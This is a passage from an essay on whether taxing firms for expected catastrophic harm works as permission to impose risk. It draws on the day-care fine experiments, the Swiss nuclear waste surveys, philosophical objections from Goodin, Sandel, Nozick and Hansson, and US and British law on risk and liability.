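If people have a right not to be put at risk of death, a firm may still wrong them even if it has paid the government for the risk. In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) distinguished two kinds of payment that the law can require. A price is a payment for doing something the law permits, such as parking at a meter, while a sanction is a payment for doing something the law forbids, such as blocking a fire hydrant. The two drivers might pay the same amount, but only the second has done anything wrong. A tax on expected harm is a price, so a firm that pays it has legal permission to impose the risk.

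People also respond differently to prices and sanctions. Under a price, a person's costs rise smoothly with the activity, so a small change in the price changes what people do. Under a sanction, costs jump when a person crosses the legal limit, so most people stay just within it even if the penalty is somewhat too low. Cooter therefore favored prices where officials can measure the harm, and sanctions where they are surer of what people ought to do.

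A government that takes a fee from a dangerous plant is permitting a risk that the neighbors never agreed to. It doesn't own their lives the way a city owns the street where it sells parking. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three kinds of rules. Under a property rule, nobody may take what is yours without agreeing on a price with you. Under a liability rule, someone may take it and pay a price that a court or the government sets. An inalienability rule stops you from selling it. An ex ante charge puts the neighbors' safety under a liability rule, with payment due before any harm. The neighbors can't refuse, and the money usually goes to somebody else.

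### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence that a payment can work as permission is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of how often parents were late to pick up their children from ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six centers chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents arrived more than ten minutes late. The centers dropped the fine after week 16. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per center each week.

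| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness, and stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for the service. Or they may have worried that a center would do something unpleasant, such as expelling the child, and concluded from the fine that nothing worse would happen.

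The fine was also close to the market price of the extra childcare. Parents rarely came more than half an hour late, and half an hour of babysitting cost 7.5 to 10 shekels. So the extra lateness doesn't show that the fine failed as a price in the economic sense, although the teachers who stayed late got none of the money.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib, objected that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he wasn't allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini then ran a follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), at ten centers whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again, especially among families that had often been late before. But when researchers described the same situation in an online survey, respondents reported less lateness with a fine, and the effect disappeared when the fine was removed.

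A real fine also worked in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pickups fell by about 40 percent in 2013, the first year of the fine. They had to estimate the 2012 total from 11 of the town's 32 centers, but in those 11 the number fell from 271 to 157 between January and May. The town charged between €1 and €10 per quarter hour, depending on income, and warned that it might exclude families who were repeatedly late. It had also planned the fine for a year with a group that included parents, and explained it as a matter of respect for the staff. We can't tell from one town which of these features mattered. The threat of exclusion fits the second explanation for Haifa, though, since parents in Asnières had no reason to think that a fine was the worst that could happen.

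Experimental evidence suggests that the form of the payment matters too. In *Fines vs. Fees*, Teixeira (2024) let online participants take money from one another. Some faced a fixed fee before taking anything, and others faced an equal fine afterward. The fee reduced the total taken, while the fine had no significant effect. This gives some support to charging in advance, but under both penalties the people who still took money took more of it. A flat charge on firms might similarly drive some out without restraining the rest.

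### Paying people to live near nuclear waste

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community, then asked again with an offer of compensation. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that acceptance fell from 50.8 to 24.6 percent in one survey of 305 people, and from 41.0 to 27.4 percent in another of 206. The size of the offer did not affect acceptance.

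Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that money displaced a sense of civic duty. An offer of money might also make a site seem more dangerous, though few respondents said they had taken it that way. Respondents lost nothing by refusing money in a survey, and the same people answered both questions, so some may have refused to avoid looking as if they could be bought. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that compensating people will make a risk acceptable to them.

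### Do firms behave like parents?

A parent who comes late has to face the teacher. In a large company, the shareholders who gain from a risk never meet the people who bear it, and the managers who decide on it may not either, so a fee probably has less guilt to remove. The evidence from firms in earlier sections, such as the Michigan gas stations that had to buy risk-priced insurance, also suggests that charging firms for risk leads them to take less of it.

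The other explanation for the Haifa result applies to firms at least as well as to parents. A company may be careful because it isn't sure how a regulator will react to a bad safety record. If the regulator introduces a small charge and does nothing else, the company learns that a bad record will bring only that charge.

Suppose the managers of the plant in the first section would take the $1 million precaution out of duty. If the government charges only a tenth of the expected harm, the precaution saves $500,000 a year in fees. Managers who decide that the fee covers what they owe the neighbors will then skip the precaution, and expected harm will rise by $5 million a year. If the charge is more than a fifth of the expected harm, the precaution saves more in fees than it costs, so managers have a reason to take it even without a sense of duty. The experiments are therefore a good argument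 against token charges but a weak one against charges near the expected harm.

### Buying permission to do wrong

Some philosophers would object even if the charge worked perfectly. Robert Goodin, in *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994), compares charges on pollution to the pardons that the medieval Church sold to sinners. He argues that the government sells something that isn't its to sell, that the payment makes a wrong look acceptable, and that the rich can afford to do what others can't. Michael Sandel made a similar argument about pollution permits in *It's Immoral to Buy the Right to Pollute* (1997). A fine tells a company that the community condemns what it did, while a fee is just another business cost. If a rich hiker throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon and happily pays the $100 fine, he has still done wrong, and he has mistaken the fine for a fee.

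Goodin's and Sandel's arguments work well for littering because nobody needs to litter. They work less well for risk, because almost every useful activity puts somebody in a little danger. Few people think driving carefully is wrong, although every trip carries some chance of killing a pedestrian. If the charge is accurate and falls when a firm takes precautions, the firm will pay for a risk only when removing it would cost more than the expected harm. Goodin and Sandel would need to show that imposing even this remaining risk is wrong.

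In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks why people shouldn't be free to violate each other's rights as long as they pay full compensation. One of his answers is that people would live in fear. If anyone could break your arm as long as they compensated you, you would be afraid of it happening, and you would get nothing for that fear if your arm was never broken. Another is that compensation only restores victims to where they were, whereas someone who could refuse might bargain for a share of the gains. So he would forbid acts that people would fear even if they were sure of compensation, and would allow some others when it is impractical to ask for consent first.

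The case for prohibiting a risky act is stronger when the act could kill, since nobody can compensate the dead. But Nozick saw that a ban on every act with some chance of killing would ban nearly everything, and he found no principled way to decide which of them to ban. He added that society owes compensation to people it forbids from doing a normal activity because it is risky, such as driving with epilepsy, but not to someone it forbids from playing Russian roulette on a stranger.

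Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving may pass this test, because drivers endanger each other and all of them get to drive. A plant that endangers one town to make cheap chemicals for customers elsewhere fails it. Paying a $10 million tax to the national treasury would not change that, though spending the money on the town might. The test works well for identifying unfair risks, but it gives little guidance on how much a plant should spend on safety.

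### A charge below the limit and a ban above it

Economists reply that the usual alternative to charging for a risk is to allow it without charge. A reactor that meets the NRC's safety rules may run, and nobody bills its owner for the risk that remains. The license gives the owner permission, and would do so with or without a fee. The objection to selling permission applies only if the government would otherwise have refused it.

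A government can refuse permission above some level of risk and charge a fee below it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive already has suitable thresholds, set out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as normally unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, firms must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

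If an explosion at the $100 million plant would kill everyone next door, those neighbors face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year, ten times the British limit. The plant would have to close or become much safer, however much tax it offered to pay. If it cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, it could run and pay $1 million a year. A ban may also send a message that a price doesn't. *Crowding-in, crowding-out and over-crowding* (Perino, Panzone and Swanson, 2011) found in a supermarket experiment that carbon labels and product bans strengthened shoppers' own motivation to choose cleaner goods.

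A limit on individual risk and a charge on total expected harm address different dangers. A risk of 1 in a million a year for each person is tiny, but across a country of 300 million people it amounts to 300 expected deaths a year. A firm could impose that risk for free under the limit but would have to pay under the charge.

### Have fees protected firms from other rules?

Legislatures have often given firms legal protection in return for payments, but mainly when the money compensates the people harmed.

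| Payment | Who benefits from the money | Legal protection for the payer |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation premiums | Injured workers | Workers generally can't sue their employer |
| Vaccine tax | People injured by vaccines | They must claim from the fund before suing, and can't sue over a vaccine's design |
| Reactor owners' insurance and shared pool | People harmed by an accident | A cap on the industry's liability |
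| Superfund taxes | Communities near abandoned waste sites | None |

Polluters stayed liable under Superfund whether or not its taxes were in force. Paying the oil spill tax didn't protect refineries from liability either, although shipowners, who didn't pay it, have a limit on theirs.

The nuclear cap shows how a payment can help justify protection. Congress adopted it because companies wouldn't build reactors without it. In return for government cover, owners paid a fee of $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat a reactor could produce, or $90,000 for a large one. If the fee was a price for the protection, it was very low, since even the lowest estimate of the cap's value given earlier, which is for a later period, is more than six times $90,000.

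People living near two planned nuclear power stations challenged the cap on liability, and a trial judge struck it down, partly because he thought it encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court reversed him in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It held that a guaranteed fund, simpler claims and Congress's promise to act if the money ran out were a fair substitute for the right to sue. The payments therefore helped to shield owners from liability, but not from regulation. The Court noted that the cap left licensing untouched, and the NRC tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident a year later.

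Firms sometimes ask for protection from lawsuits and regulation in return for paying a fee. In 2017, a group led by the former secretaries of state James Baker and George Shultz proposed an American carbon tax of $40 a ton. In exchange, Congress would end lawsuits against companies over their emissions and repeal many climate regulations. The group had dropped the protection from lawsuits by 2019, and Congress never passed the tax. A law that introduces a catastrophe charge can rule out such a trade by stating that payment is no defense in court and doesn't limit a regulator's power to close a plant.

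### Paying the state or paying the neighbors

Nozick and Hansson both give reasons to pay the people at risk, but experiments suggest that a payment feels more like a purchase when it goes to them. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid subjects to do a task they had promised to do. If they broke the promise, a partner had to do the task instead. When subjects had to compensate the partner for breaking the promise, the more public-spirited ones broke it more often and the more selfish ones less often. When the payment went to the experimenter instead, the public-spirited subjects became more likely to keep their word. If firms respond similarly, a charge deters better when it is paid to the state, even though paying the people at risk is fairer.

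Cash payments would also be small. If the plant put a million people at risk, its $10 million annual charge would give each of them $10. Some would find that insulting, as many of the Swiss respondents seem to have, and under a liability rule they would have to accept it. Spending the money on their evacuation routes, medical care or insurance would probably cause less offense, and it would satisfy more of Hansson's test than a payment to the treasury.

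Neighbors may care more about having a say than about the money. Frey (1997) argues in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect* that letting citizens vote directly on policies tends to raise civic virtue. A local vote is the nearest practical equivalent of a property rule for a risk that falls on thousands of people, because requiring each person's consent would let anyone block a project. Voters in the canton of Nidwalden, where the first Swiss survey took place, turned down plans for the repository in 1995 and again in 2002. Switzerland then passed a law that removed the cantons' power to veto such sites.
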